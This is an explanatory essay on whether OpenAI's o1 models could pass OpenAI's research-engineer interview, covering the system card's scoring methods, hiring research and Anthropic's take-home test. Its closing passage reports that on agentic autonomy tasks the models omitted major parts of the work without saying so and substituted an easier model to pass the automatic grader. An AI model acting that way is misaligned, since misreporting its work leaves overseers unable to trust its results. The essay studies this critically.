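# The claim that OpenAI's o1 could pass OpenAI's own hiring interview

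## What was claimed and how it spread

In September 2024, OpenAI released two language models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and reported that they scored highly on questions from its own job interviews. Within a week, a stronger claim was circulating that o1 could pass OpenAI's interview for research engineers "at a 90-100% rate", and that the company therefore had little reason to keep hiring people. The claim is part of a wider argument over whether AI will replace programmers, but unlike most of that argument, it rests on a published test result.

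### The models and the system card

OpenAI trained its o1 large language models to work through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering. It did this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. o1-preview is an early version of the main model, and o1-mini is a faster version that OpenAI describes as particularly effective at coding. The full o1 followed in December 2024. The hiring claim comes from a different document than the *o1 System Card* (2024) that OpenAI published for that release.

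That earlier document is the system card that OpenAI (2024) published on 12 September. A system card describes the safety tests a developer ran on a model and gives their results. Most of the 43 pages in OpenAI's card have nothing to do with jobs. OpenAI tested whether the models refuse harmful requests, whether they resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get round those refusals), and how often they make up facts or rely on stereotypes. It also gave outside evaluators, including Apollo Research and METR, access to run their own tests. The interview questions are on page 28, in the chapter on the Preparedness Framework.

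The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's scheme for tracking capabilities that could lead to catastrophe. In 2024 it covered four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. A model could rate Low, Medium, High or Critical in each. Under the framework, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it rated Medium or below after safety training, and could develop a model further only if it rated High or below. No single test result determined a rating. OpenAI's Preparedness team treated the results as indicators, and a Safety Advisory Group then decided. The group rated both o1 models Medium overall, because of persuasion and CBRN, and Low for model autonomy.

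OpenAI used the interview questions to assess model autonomy, the category for a model's ability to copy itself out of its developer's control, improve itself or acquire resources. Research engineers at an AI company write and run code to prepare data, train models, work out why training runs fail and build tools for other researchers. A model that could do all this at OpenAI could help build its own successor, which is presumably why the safety report included a hiring test. OpenAI's two other indicators of autonomy were SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults from projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a group of longer tasks at a computer terminal. In its overview of the three indicators, OpenAI labelled the interview questions "Basic short horizon ML expertise" (ML stands for machine learning).

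### The Windows Central article

The clearest surviving version of the hiring claim is in *OpenAI o1 might be the final nail in coding's coffin*, an article by Kevin Okemwa that the technology site Windows Central had published by 19 September 2024. The rest of the headline is a question in quotation marks: if o1 can pass OpenAI's research-engineer interview for coding at a rate of 90-100%, "why would they continue to hire actual human engineers?" In the summary at the top of the article, Okemwa drops the "if" and writes that the models "have passed" the interview at that rate, citing "benchmarks shared".

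The rest of the article contains little about the interview. Okemwa cites Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, who had predicted that coding might be finished as a career for the next generation and recommended biology, education, manufacturing or farming. He also quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, who thought most developers might no longer be coding in about 24 months, and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who expected some creative jobs to disappear. All three are forecasts by executives of companies that sell AI or the means to run it, and none is evidence of whether the two models passed a hiring process. The headline relies on the interview figure, which is the only item in the article that looks like a measurement of what the new models could do.

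Okemwa leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge that figure. He does not mention that there were 18 coding questions, or that the scores at the top of the range came from allowing 128 attempts at each. He also omits the 97 multiple-choice questions, on which the o1 models scored between 74 and 80%. The words "for coding" keep his claim technically accurate, but he reports only the better of the two results. He does not mention OpenAI's caveat that such questions take about an hour while real research takes months or longer, or that OpenAI rated both models Low for the capability the questions were meant to help assess.

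He also names the wrong model. The summary refers to "OpenAI o1 and o1-mini", but the interview scores belong to o1-preview and o1-mini, and OpenAI had not yet released the full o1. OpenAI is partly to blame, because it had titled the document "OpenAI o1 System Card" and written that the evaluations "pertain to the full family of o1 models". In December, it added to the confusion by describing o1 on its system-card web page as "the next model in this series (previously OpenAI o1‑preview)".

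Two readers commented under the article, and both thought it overblown. One of them, fjtorres5591, argued that neural networks, however large and well trained, level off at an error rate too high for software on which lives or businesses depend. The commenter thought AI-written code might do for games, but that whole industries would accept only code a person had vetted, so somebody would still have to instruct the model and check its work. The premise about error rates is sweeping, and the commenter gave no figure for o1. The conclusion would still hold if errors were just frequent and serious enough to make checking worthwhile.

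The other reader, CadErik, complained of catchy titles and thin analysis. CadErik rated the models as average junior developers at best, but thought even that might put some people out of work. CadErik had no doubt that AI would pass interviews, but objected that interviews "do not require to solve actual problems".

### The missing first post

The quotation marks in the headline suggest that the sentence came from somebody else, but Okemwa doesn't name a speaker in the article. Web searches for the sentence lead only to Windows Central's own pages, which are the article, its forum thread, and the *OpenAI o1* page that collects the site's coverage of the model. On that last page, the full headline appears above a line about coding being "dead in the water". The original may have been a post on X, or a comment on Reddit or Hacker News, but its author, date and reach are unknown. The quotation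 marks are the only basis for inferring that the claim circulated on social media before the article.

The "90-100%" figure may combine two results reported in *ChatGPT o1*, the transcript of a YouTube video recorded within about a day of the release. The reviewer, who runs a reasoning test called SimpleBench and had read the full system card, reports that the models scored "almost 100%" on the 18 coding questions when given 128 attempts, and that o1-mini, in the version without its final safety training, scored "around 90%" on the first try. Allowing 128 attempts is a far more generous measure than allowing one, so if the range arose this way, it is not the spread of a single score.

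No evidence links the video to the headline, and anybody could have read similar values off OpenAI's chart. But the reviewer gave the number of questions and the number of attempts in a single sentence, so even a short retelling could include those conditions. The reviewer also warned viewers about the gap between the models' best and worst performances. o1-mini, which did very well on OpenAI's coding questions, scored below 20% in the reviewer's informal runs of SimpleBench, whose questions about space, time and social situations most people find easy.

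### OpenAI's wording, and another reading of the same card

Much of the claim as it was later retold was already in OpenAI's own wording. OpenAI begins its description of the test by saying that it measures the models' "ability to pass OpenAI's Research Engineer interview loop". At technology companies, a loop is the full round of interviews a candidate goes through, usually with several interviewers. OpenAI instead gave the models 115 questions made from its internal question bank.

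OpenAI was more careful in the overview table on the same page, which describes the multiple-choice questions as "derived from OpenAI ML interview topics" and says the coding problems "match problems given in OpenAI interviews". Both descriptions fit a test that resembles part of an interview, but the phrase "interview loop" at least invites readers to think of the whole process. The caveat about longer tasks doesn't correct that impression. It warns that "strong interview performance" does not necessarily carry over to months of research, which assumes that the models' results counted as interview performance. A journalist could have concluded from that sentence and the high scores in the coding chart that the models had "passed", if he had not read further.

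Readers who came to the card with other questions drew nearly the opposite conclusion. On LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety, Stein-Perlman (2024), in *OpenAI o1*, linked to the card on the day of the release and highlighted what METR and Apollo Research had found. One commenter on the post looked through the card for surprises relevant to misuse and alignment. Despite large gains on GPQA (a set of hard science questions) and Codeforces (a site for programming contests), the commenter judged that "automated AI R&D and ARA improvement appear minimal". ARA, or autonomous replication and adaptation, is a model's ability to keep itself running and spread without human help.

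The commenter based this reading on a different part of the card, the chart of METR's tests, in which the models had to carry out multi-step tasks in a virtual environment, and did not discuss the interview questions. By the commenter's count, METR had worked with the models for only about ten days, and the commenter suspected that the short time and the choice of metric might make the models look weaker than they were. Others in the thread complained, as Okemwa's readers might have, that OpenAI's announcement did not clearly distinguish o1 from the two lesser models the company had tested.

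A programmer in the same discussion had tried o1 on ordinary work and called it "an improvement but not a dramatic advance". The model set up a simple web service almost correctly at the first attempt. On a somewhat harder job, it hit a data-format error, attributed it to a cause that the debugging output had already ruled out, and pursued that explanation at length. It then diagnosed the next fault correctly without a hint. One person's experience is weak evidence of anything general, but it covers a kind of work that the interview questions leave out, where the programmer has to find out what is wrong before there is a well-defined problem to solve.

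Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of AI releases, was similarly unexcited about this part of the card. In *GPT o1* (2024), he describes cybersecurity capabilities as slowly increasing but still low, and calls model autonomy "a similar story". But he considered the release an important improvement in capabilities, and thought that a sudden leap in coding agents, if one came, would be a reason for worry as well as excitement.

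None of this refutes the interview score. OpenAI reported real gains over its previous model, GPT-4o, on the interview questions, and the LessWrong commenter did not dispute them. The disagreement is over how well success on short, self-contained problems predicts performance on other kinds of work. Okemwa's article treats the two as the same and so does not address that question.

### The claim as four premises

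There is a reasonable thought behind the headline. A company designs its interviews to find people who can do the job, and it pays for its mistakes when it hires the wrong ones. If a model meets the company's own standard, then either the model can do the work or the standard measures something less than the work, and neither answer is comfortable for the company. But to get from OpenAI's coding chart to the conclusion that it no longer needs human engineers, the argument has to rely on four premises:

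1. The models answered 90-100% of the coding questions correctly.
2. Answering the questions at that rate amounts to passing the interview.
3. Whoever passes the interview is fit to be hired.
4. Whoever is fit to be hired can do the job unaided.

The headline's conclusion requires all of them. The weaker conclusion, that the models could solve many of the coding problems OpenAI gives candidates, requires only the first, and even that depends on how many attempts the models are allowed.

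Okemwa's readers disputed the argument's conclusion. CadErik accepted that AI would pass interviews but denied that this shows it can solve real problems. Another reader, fjtorres5591, objected to the word "unaided", because somebody would have to direct the model and check its work. Neither asked where the 90-100% figure came from, or whether a set of questions without an interviewer counted as an interview.

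## What the interview questions measured

The first premise of the hiring claim is that the models answered 90-100% of OpenAI's coding questions correctly. Whether that is true depends on how many attempts they had. OpenAI plotted two scores for each model, one for a single attempt at each problem and one for 128 attempts. With 128 attempts, o1-preview and o1-mini probably reached that range, but the older GPT-4o had already reached it on a nearly identical measure. With one attempt, only one version of o1-mini seems to have come close.

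### How OpenAI scored the answers

Each of the 18 coding problems comes with unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code returns the right output for particular inputs. OpenAI's descriptions of the test include no example of a coding or multiple-choice question, so outsiders can judge the difficulty only from how well models do.

For the coding problems, pass@1 is the share a model solves with a single attempt, averaged over attempts. Pass@128 is the share for which at least one of 128 attempts is correct. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

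1 − (1 − p)^k

and the pass@k for a whole set is the average of this over the problems.

Suppose a model always solves 12 of the 18 problems and solves each of the other six in only 3% of its attempts. With one attempt at each problem, it solves 12 + 6 × 0.03 = 12.18 problems on average, so its pass@1 is about 68%. With 128 attempts at each, its chance of solving a given hard problem at least once is 1 − 0.97^128, or about 98%. It then solves 17.88 problems on average, so its pass@128 is about 99%, even though it still fails 97% of its attempts at each hard problem.

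A model that never solved the six hard problems would score 67% on both measures. The two models would be almost level on pass@1 but 32 points apart on pass@128. Pass@128 therefore distinguishes problems a model can't solve from problems it rarely solves. But a reader who sees only the 99% can't tell whether the model solves the six hard problems every time or almost never.

In practice nobody knows p, and testers have to estimate it from a sample of attempts. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a result that is too low on average. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, corrected for this by drawing n attempts, where n is at least k, and counting the number c that are correct. Their estimate for one problem is

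1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct answer. With 200 attempts of which 6 are correct, the estimate of pass@128 is 99.8%, while the simple formula with p = 0.03 gives 98.0%. The correction is small next to the gap between one attempt and 128.

### Where the 90-100% came from

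The only coding figure in the text of the September card is that o1-preview, before its safety mitigations, scored 15 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on pass@1. OpenAI printed percentages on the multiple-choice chart but not on the coding chart, so readers had to estimate absolute coding scores from the height of the bars, as the reviewer in the *ChatGPT o1* video seems to have done.

In early 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini, a small reasoning model that followed o1, scored 92% on the interview coding questions at pass@1, and called this an improvement on the o1 family. If the family includes all the versions tested in September, none of them had reached 92% on a first attempt. The o1-mini model may still have scored about 90% on its first try before mitigation, but most of the headline's range is higher than any of the models could have scored with one try, so the top of the range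 must be pass@128.

If o1-preview scored below 92% and was 15 points ahead of GPT-4o, then GPT-4o's pass@1 was below 77%. In August 2024, a month before the o1 models came out, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) listed a score of 95% for GPT-4o on the company's "research coding interview" at pass@100. GPT-4o therefore gained at least 18 points from having 100 attempts instead of one, much as the imaginary model did in the worked example.

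This comparison assumes that OpenAI used the same coding problems in both cards. OpenAI did not say in August how many there were, but the multiple-choice results suggest that the set had not changed. GPT-4o scored 61% in August and 59.8% in September, which correspond to 59 and 58 correct answers out of 97.

A score of 95% is within "90-100%", so by the headline's standard GPT-4o had passed OpenAI's coding interview before o1 was released, and with fewer attempts. Even a perfect score by o1 would have been an improvement of only five points, or less than one problem. The evidence that o1 was better at these problems is its 15-point gain on pass@1, which Okemwa did not mention.

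### Is it fair to count 128 attempts?

OpenAI says it reports pass@128 because its interviews include the unit tests in the problem statement, so one can check all of a model's answers and submit only one that passes. On this view, the other 127 attempts are rough work, and a company that wants a working program has no reason to care how many failed versions the computer discarded.

Pass@1 is in one respect a harsher standard than human candidates face. OpenAI had not trained o1-preview or o1-mini to run code, so each attempt was presumably a program the model had never tried out. A human candidate who has the tests can presumably run them, see what fails and fix it. However, o1 can at least try several strategies and notice mistakes in its chain of thought before it answers.

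OpenAI also used the questions as a safety test. For that purpose it makes sense to measure the most a model can produce under favourable conditions, since anyone using it to speed up AI research could also generate many answers and keep the ones that pass. It is also prudent to err towards overestimating a model's ability when the worry is that it might be too capable.

But pass@128 is misleading as a candidate's pass rate. Each of the 128 attempts starts from scratch, whereas a person debugging a program learns from each failure. A model that solves a problem once in 128 tries has shown little grasp of it. At an hour each, 128 attempts would take a person more than three working weeks. The method also works only because the tests come with the question. Code can pass all of those tests and still be wrong for other inputs, and a filter that uses only the tests will accept it.

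In its system card for the full o1, OpenAI used pass@1 as its main measure on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, because the tests there are hidden, unlike those in the interviews. OpenAI explained that the model has to make its change without knowing the correct tests in advance, "like a real software engineer". By that reasoning, pass@128 suits a kind of problem that engineers meet in interviews but seldom at work.

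### The multiple-choice scores

OpenAI used a different measure, cons@32 ("cons" is short for "consensus"), for the 97 multiple-choice questions because a model cannot use unit tests to find the correct option. The model answers each question 32 times, and OpenAI grades its most frequent answer. Unlike pass@128, this method selects an answer without anyone having to know which attempts are right.

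Cons@32 raises the score on questions where the model usually picks the right option and lowers it where the model usually picks the same wrong one. If a model picks the right option in 60% of its attempts and one particular wrong option in the other 40%, the vote is right about 87% of the time, counting a tie as half. If those percentages are reversed, it is right only about 13% of the time. Cons@32 is a better guide than pass@128 to the answer a model tends to give, but it is still not the score of a candidate who answers once.

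OpenAI reported these results in September:

| Model | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 73.7% | 77.3% |
| o1-preview | 80.4% | 76.8% |

OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-4o, 59.8%. The best result, 78 correct answers out of 97, came from a version of o1-preview that OpenAI did not release. The 21-point gain over GPT-4o in OpenAI's summary is for that version. The o1-preview that customers could use scored 17 points higher than GPT-4o.

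Mitigation seems to have helped o1-mini and hurt o1-preview by about the same amount. There is no obvious reason safety training would do both, and each difference is only three or four questions, so chance is the more likely explanation.

None of these scores is close to 90%. If o1-preview had solved all 18 coding problems and matched its best multiple-choice result, it would have answered 96 of the 115 questions correctly, or 83%. This total is crude because it counts a coding problem the same as a multiple-choice question, which deserves less of an interviewer's time. But it is below the headline's range even though it allows 128 attempts at each coding problem and a vote among 32 answers to each multiple-choice question.

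### How much 18 problems can show

Each coding problem counts for 5.6 percentage points, so the range from 90% to 100% covers less than two problems, and the 15-point gain OpenAI reported for o1-preview equals 2.7 problems.

Eighteen problems also give only a rough estimate of how a model would do on others of the same kind. If the 18 are a random sample of everything OpenAI might ask, and a model solves all of them, the 95% confidence interval (exact binomial) for its success rate on the wider pool runs from about 81% to 100%, so the model could still fail nearly one problem in five. For a model that solves 16, the interval is roughly 65% to 99%.

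Running the model many times on each problem gives a precise estimate of how it does on these 18, but doesn't make up for the problems that OpenAI left out. The assumption of random sampling is also generous. The coding problems had to be self-contained and have tests a computer could run, and such problems may well be easier for a model than the rest of OpenAI's question bank.

The multiple-choice set is large enough to support a firmer conclusion. GPT-4o answered 58 of the 97 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval of about 50% to 69%. Before mitigation, o1-preview answered 78 correctly, which gives an interval of about 71% to 87%. The intervals do not overlap, so the improvement over GPT-4o is very unlikely to be luck. The scores of the o1 versions are too close together to rank this way. Comparing them question by question might work better, but OpenAI published only the totals.

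The small number of coding problems probably also explains why the full o1 showed a smaller gain on coding than o1-preview had. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 after mitigation was 18 points ahead of GPT-4o on the multiple-choice questions but only 10 points ahead on coding at pass@1, where o1-preview had been 15 points ahead in September. These figures don't establish a decline, because the five-point difference in coding gains is less than one problem and the September figure was for a version without mitigations. OpenAI ran the December interview test on what it calls a near-final checkpoint, a version of the model saved shortly before release. The company judged that the later changes, mostly to how well the model followed formats and instructions, did not affect the results.

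### Later models and the end of the test's usefulness

Within seven months of the headline, the coding questions had become too easy to be of much use. The scores below are the ones OpenAI stated in the text of each card.

| Model | Date of card | Coding | Multiple choice (cons@32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 95% at pass@100 | 61% |
| o1-preview, before mitigation | September 2024 | 15 points above GPT-4o at pass@1 | 80.4% |
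| o1, after mitigation | December 2024 | 10 points above GPT-4o at pass@1 | 18 points above GPT-4o |
| o3-mini, after mitigation | January 2025 | 92% at pass@1 | level with o1 |
| Deep research, with browsing | February 2025 | 79% | 78% |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | near-perfect | similar to o1 |

The o3-mini score, which came about four months after the article, is the first in this series that would have justified the headline's number without counting repeated attempts. In April 2025, OpenAI reported near-perfect coding scores for its next reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and wrote, "It seems this evaluation is saturated." A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. The first premise was therefore premature for o1 but fairly described the models that followed it, at least for the coding half.

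Deep research, a system that searches the web and writes reports, is an exception to the upward trend. OpenAI found that it scored 13 points lower than o3-mini on the coding questions. That is a little over two of the 18 problems, so the gap may not mean much. But deep research did considerably better than o3-mini on parts of longer tasks at a computer terminal, which is a reason to be careful about treating the interview score as a general measure of skill.

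The multiple-choice scores hardly changed during this period. OpenAI noted in April that all its models since o1 had scored similarly. Deep research scored 78%, which means it missed about 21 of the 97 questions. OpenAI doesn't explain why the scores stayed level. Some of the questions may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key, so 80% could be close to the highest achievable score. The questions may also depend on practical knowledge that the models hadn't picked up from their training data. Without the questions, nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right.

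The models might also have seen some of the questions before. OpenAI considered both sets uncontaminated, meaning that the answers were not available to the models in advance, but it conceded that some of its interview questions could have leaked online. Its one piece of evidence against leaks was that web access raised deep research's multiple-choice score by only 2 points and lowered its coding score, so the system was probably not looking up the answers. But a model may have seen a leaked question during training, and it would then know the answer with or without the web. The size of any such effect is unknown, but it would make the scores overstate how well models handle new problems.

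OpenAI declared the coding questions saturated without saying whether it would stop using them. It repeated its September caveat about longer tasks almost word for word and still presented the test as a measure of whether models could pass its interview loop.

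## Whether answering the questions amounts to being hired

The second and third premises of the hiring claim are that answering the coding questions amounts to passing the interview, and that whoever passes is fit to be hired. Even a perfect score on the questions would not settle these premises, because they depend on what else OpenAI's interviews involve and on whether an interview result means the same thing for a model as for a person.

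### How OpenAI hires

According to OpenAI's *Interview guide*, the company first reviews a candidate's résumé and then arranges introductory calls about past work, motivation and goals. Candidates then take one or more skills assessments, which vary by team and can be a pair-coding interview (writing code with an interviewer), a take-home project or a technical test. Those who pass typically have four to six hours of final interviews with four to six people. OpenAI may also ask for references.

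The guide is undated, but two of OpenAI's recruiting staff gave a similar account a year after the o1 release, at an event recorded in OpenAI's *Careers at The Frontier* (2025). Sarah Warkov, who finds and screens candidates, advised them to practise in CoderPad, an online coding platform where they would have no autocomplete or debugger and would have to explain their thinking aloud. She often asks candidates about the biggest technical challenge they have faced, and cares more about how they overcame it than about the challenge itself. Red Avila, who usually meets candidates later, asks them to imagine that the job isn't working out after six months and to say why.

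Coding is still a large part of the process. Harvard FAS Career Services' *How to Get and Ace Interviews at OpenAI* (2025) says that the coding questions tend to be very hard and that OpenAI's interviews focus much more on coding than on research. This is advice to job-seekers, not data, but if it is right, the 18 coding problems test a skill that OpenAI values highly. The guide also describes the questions as general software engineering, not machine learning, whereas OpenAI refers to "self-contained ML challenges" when discussing the models' results. It is therefore unclear how well the 18 problems represent the hard questions the guide describes.

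### What the question set leaves out

o1-preview and o1-mini answered a fixed set of questions without an interviewer. No one was there to clarify a question, ask them to defend an answer or discuss past research with them. An interviewer who suspects that a candidate has memorised a solution can change the problem halfway through, but a fixed set of questions doesn't allow this. No future colleague judged what working with the models would be like.

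Some of these omissions hardly matter to the hiring claim. OpenAI's recruiters look for humility and commitment to the company's mission, but a coding tool doesn't need humility to be useful. A defender of the headline could say that employers ask about motivation because people lose interest and leave, so they don't need to ask about it when the candidate is a model.

That reply doesn't cover the code itself. In engineering interviews, OpenAI generally looks for well-designed solutions, high-quality code, optimal performance and good test coverage. The unit tests that come with the 18 problems reveal little about whether another engineer could read or extend a model's program. OpenAI also supplies the tests, so a model doesn't have to work out what to test.

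The multiple-choice questions are even less like a real interview. Neither the guide nor the two recruiters mention multiple choice, although a "technical test" could include it. OpenAI probably turned interview topics into multiple-choice questions so that a computer could mark the answers.

OpenAI did something similar elsewhere in the September system card with QuantBench, a set of 25 puzzles from competitions that trading firms run to find promising recruits. The puzzles have short answers, but OpenAI made a five-option multiple-choice version, partly to make the marking unambiguous and partly because the models couldn't solve most of the puzzles.

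Offering options raises scores. On this version of QuantBench, o1-mini scored 50% before mitigation, while random guessing would score 20%. If the model knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest, its expected score would be

k + 0.2 × (1 − k)

which equals 50% when k is 37.5%. OpenAI doesn't say how many options its interview questions have, so outsiders can't make the same correction to o1-preview's 80%.

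### No pass mark, human scores or contamination check

OpenAI presents the test as measuring the ability to "pass" its interviews, but gives no pass mark in its account of the results. A real candidate answers a handful of questions, and the outcome can depend heavily on how the company combines the results. Suppose a candidate faces three coding problems and has a 90% chance of solving each, independently of the others. If the company requires all three, the candidate passes with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. If it allows one failure, the probability is about 97%.

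OpenAI also reports no human scores on these questions, so 77% on the multiple-choice set could be higher than most successful applicants would score or lower than most rejected applicants would. OpenAI did compare models with people elsewhere in the card. It had 44 biology experts compare models' answers with other experts' answers, and it measured the models' persuasive writing against arguments by Reddit users.

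OpenAI presumably had records of how candidates did on the coding problems, though interviewers may have judged each performance as a whole instead of counting the problems solved. To get human scores on the multiple-choice questions, it would probably have had to ask people to take the test.

In September, OpenAI also did not report checking whether the interview questions, or close variants of them, were in the models' training data, which included web data and paywalled material from partners. It later conceded that some of the questions could have leaked.

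Searching for a question's exact wording would not rule out that the model saw the solution in training, because a reworded question can have the same solution. A better check would be to test the model on new problems of the same kind and difficulty and see whether its scores fall. Human candidates also practise on leaked questions, but none has read as much of the web as a language model processes in training.

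### Why interviews predict how people perform

Even for people, passing an interview is only moderate evidence that someone will be good at the job. Psychologists who study hiring measure a selection method by its validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance, often as rated by a supervisor. A validity of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

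Estimating validity is difficult because employers don't see how the people they turned down would have performed. If they hire only high scorers, the scores of those hired cover a narrow range, and the correlation looks weaker than it would across all applicants. Researchers have long adjusted their estimates upwards to allow for this. But Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, conclude that the adjustments were often much too large. Sackett and colleagues compare their new estimates with those in a well-known 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter:

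| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | .51 | .42 |
| Work samples | .54 | .33 |
| Cognitive ability tests | .51 | .31 |
| Unstructured interviews | .38 | .19 |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets nearly the same questions, and interviewers score the answers against a common standard. This method ranked highest in the new estimates, just ahead of job knowledge tests (.40).

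If interview scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .42 means that someone in the top half at interview has about a 64% chance of being in the top half at work, compared with 50% for someone chosen at random. Other researchers object that the new estimates correct too little, but even the older figure of .51 raises the chance only to 67%.

OpenAI's question set is probably closer to a job knowledge test combined with a short work sample than to a structured interview. But these validity figures all come from studies of people, and there is a particular reason to doubt that they apply to models.

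People who have the skills an employer tests tend to have others it doesn't test. Sackett and colleagues cite correlations between cognitive ability and job knowledge (.48), work samples (.38) and structured interviews (.30). Experience also links skills. Somebody who can write a correct program within an hour has usually spent years around software, and has probably learned to find things in unfamiliar code and to notice when a request makes no sense. So an interviewer can leave much of this untested and still choose reasonably well.

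A model gets its skills from training instead of years on the job. It could be excellent at hour-long exercises and still lack abilities that almost every successful applicant has. An interview designed for people might not reveal this, because interviewers have had little reason to test for those abilities.

The same questions might still help predict how well a model does other work, since a model that gets better at interview problems may well get better at other tasks too. To find out how much they help, researchers would have to compare many models' interview scores with their performance on real engineering work. Deep research trailed o3-mini only on the shorter problems, which suggests that the two are only loosely related.

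### Anthropic's take-home test

A much stronger case for the hiring claim comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, by Tristan Hume (January 2026), describes a take-home test he created for performance engineers, who make code run as fast as possible on AI chips. Candidates get a slow program for a simulated chip and rewrite it to finish in fewer clock cycles. They had four hours at first and later two, and they could use AI tools. More than 1,000 people have completed the test, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic.

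Unlike OpenAI's question set, this test has a passing threshold and human scores on the same task. There is also some anecdotal evidence that it predicts how well people perform on the job. One early candidate scored far above everyone else, and soon after joining he found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. But Hume gives no correlation between test scores and later performance.

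Before Claude Opus 4 was released, Hume tried it on the test, and it wrote a faster program than almost all candidates had managed in four hours. He then made the test harder by starting it at the point where Opus 4 began to struggle. Claude Opus 4.5 met the new version's passing threshold in under an hour.

The model stopped at that point on the grounds that the chip's memory bandwidth (how fast it can move data) ruled out further gains, which is also what most people conclude. After Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, it found the trick needed to reach that count. By the end of two hours, it had matched the best score a human had achieved in that time.

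The hint complicates the comparison, though the person who set that score had also used Claude 4 heavily. In a system that let it use more computing power, Opus 4.5 improved to 1,579 cycles in two hours, compared with roughly 1,790 for the best human. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* had already announced that the model beat every candidate within the time limit. According to a footnote, that result came from running several attempts in parallel and selecting among them, which is somewhat like pass@128.

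People did better when they had more time. According to Hume, the fastest human solution was substantially better than anything Claude had achieved, even in runs lasting many hours. Anthropic says in its footnote that without a time limit, the model matched the best-ever candidate. These statements are hard to reconcile unless Anthropic meant the best candidate who kept to the limit. Hume's account is later and much more detailed.

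A model had therefore met the passing standard of a real hiring test at Anthropic. But the take-home is only one part of Anthropic's hiring process, and the company notes that it doesn't test collaboration, communication or the instincts people develop over years. Anthropic kept hiring, and Hume writes that it still needs more strong engineers. They now spend more of their time on difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that those systems are correct and simplifying code that Claude has written. He finds these skills hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context.

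Anthropic's continued hiring, including the invitation to apply in Hume's post, doesn't prove that the model was unfit for the job. A company can need more engineers even while a model does part of the work each of them used to do. The change Hume describes somewhat supports the idea behind the headline, since the model does seem to have taken over part of the old job.

Hume responded by changing the test again. He decided against banning AI tools, because people still had a vital role in the work and he thought they should be able to show it with the tools they would use on the job. He also worried that if candidates had to beat Claude, it would work so fast that they might spend the two hours trying to understand what it had done.

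Hume first replaced the test with a version of a hard problem from his own work. Opus 4.5 solved it when given longer to think, and he suspects the model's training data contained plenty of material on similar problems. He then settled on puzzles with a tiny, unusual set of instructions, on which people could still outperform the model. Early scores fit well with the quality of candidates' past work, but he regrets that the new test is less like the job.

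Anthropic also still uses a live interview question that earlier Claude models had learned to solve, because its other live questions are no more resistant to AI. A question can remain useful for comparing people after models can solve it, as long as candidates have to answer it themselves. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's coding interview would still have been useful even if o1 had solved every problem in it.

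## What the scores show about autonomy

The fourth premise of the hiring claim is that anyone fit to be hired can do the job unaided. This premise is the closest to OpenAI's own concerns because it is about autonomy. OpenAI rated the models' autonomy risk Low because it found that neither o1-preview nor o1-mini advanced self-exfiltration, self-improvement or resource acquisition enough to indicate medium risk.

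The rating does not refute the premise by itself, because a model could be a good engineer without being able to copy itself out of the company's control. But OpenAI ran other autonomy tests, and some of them are much closer to an engineer's work than an interview is.

### One-hour tasks and month-long projects

OpenAI's caveat about the interview questions is that they take about an hour each, while real machine-learning research takes from one month to more than a year. A simple calculation shows why length matters. Suppose a model gets any given hour of work right with probability 99%, and a single uncorrected mistake spoils the project. A month contains about 160 working hours, so the model's chance of finishing a one-month project is

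0.99^160 ≈ 0.20

or one in five. If it gets each hour right with probability 95%, the chance falls to about 0.03%.

No engineer gets 99 hours in 100 right either. Engineers finish long projects by noticing that something is wrong, finding the cause and fixing it. The interview questions barely test that ability, because OpenAI supplies the tests and pass@128 counts a problem as solved if any one of 128 attempts succeeds. A model could be excellent at one-hour problems and still be bad at recovering from its own mistakes, so only longer tasks can show whether it has this ability.

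### The longer tests of the o1 models

OpenAI ran the o1 models on 477 of the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The versions it tested fixed between 28.4% and 38.4% of them, while GPT-4o had fixed 33.2% of the full set. A nearly finished o1-preview with its safety training in place scored lowest. The final o1-preview reached 41.4%, which OpenAI said did not change its rating.

The version of o1-preview without mitigations can be compared with GPT-4o on both tests. It scored 15 points higher on the interview coding problems but only 5 points higher on SWE-bench Verified. Although points on different tests are not equivalent, the interview result makes the progress from GPT-4o look greater. The smaller gain rests on more evidence, because it represents about 25 problems, while the larger one represents fewer than three.

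SWE-bench Verified is an imperfect guide, and OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. The test conditions may also have lowered the o1 models' scores. OpenAI had not trained the models to run code or edit files, so it tested them with a scaffold, software that supplies a model with material and acts on its output.

OpenAI's agentic tasks were more open-ended. The hardest was to write a web server that gives access to a language model and checks users' requests through the Bitcoin network. Another was to get Mistral 7B, a small language model, running inside Docker, which runs software in isolated containers. The third was to open an account with a cloud provider and start a machine with a powerful graphics chip. OpenAI also set easier versions and single steps of these tasks, such as starting a container or creating a Bitcoin wallet.

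The models did well on many of the steps but completed none of the three main tasks. Some runs of the first two tasks passed the automatic grader. OpenAI's staff read those runs and found that the models had left out major parts without reporting it. In several, the model had replaced Mistral 7B with an easier one.

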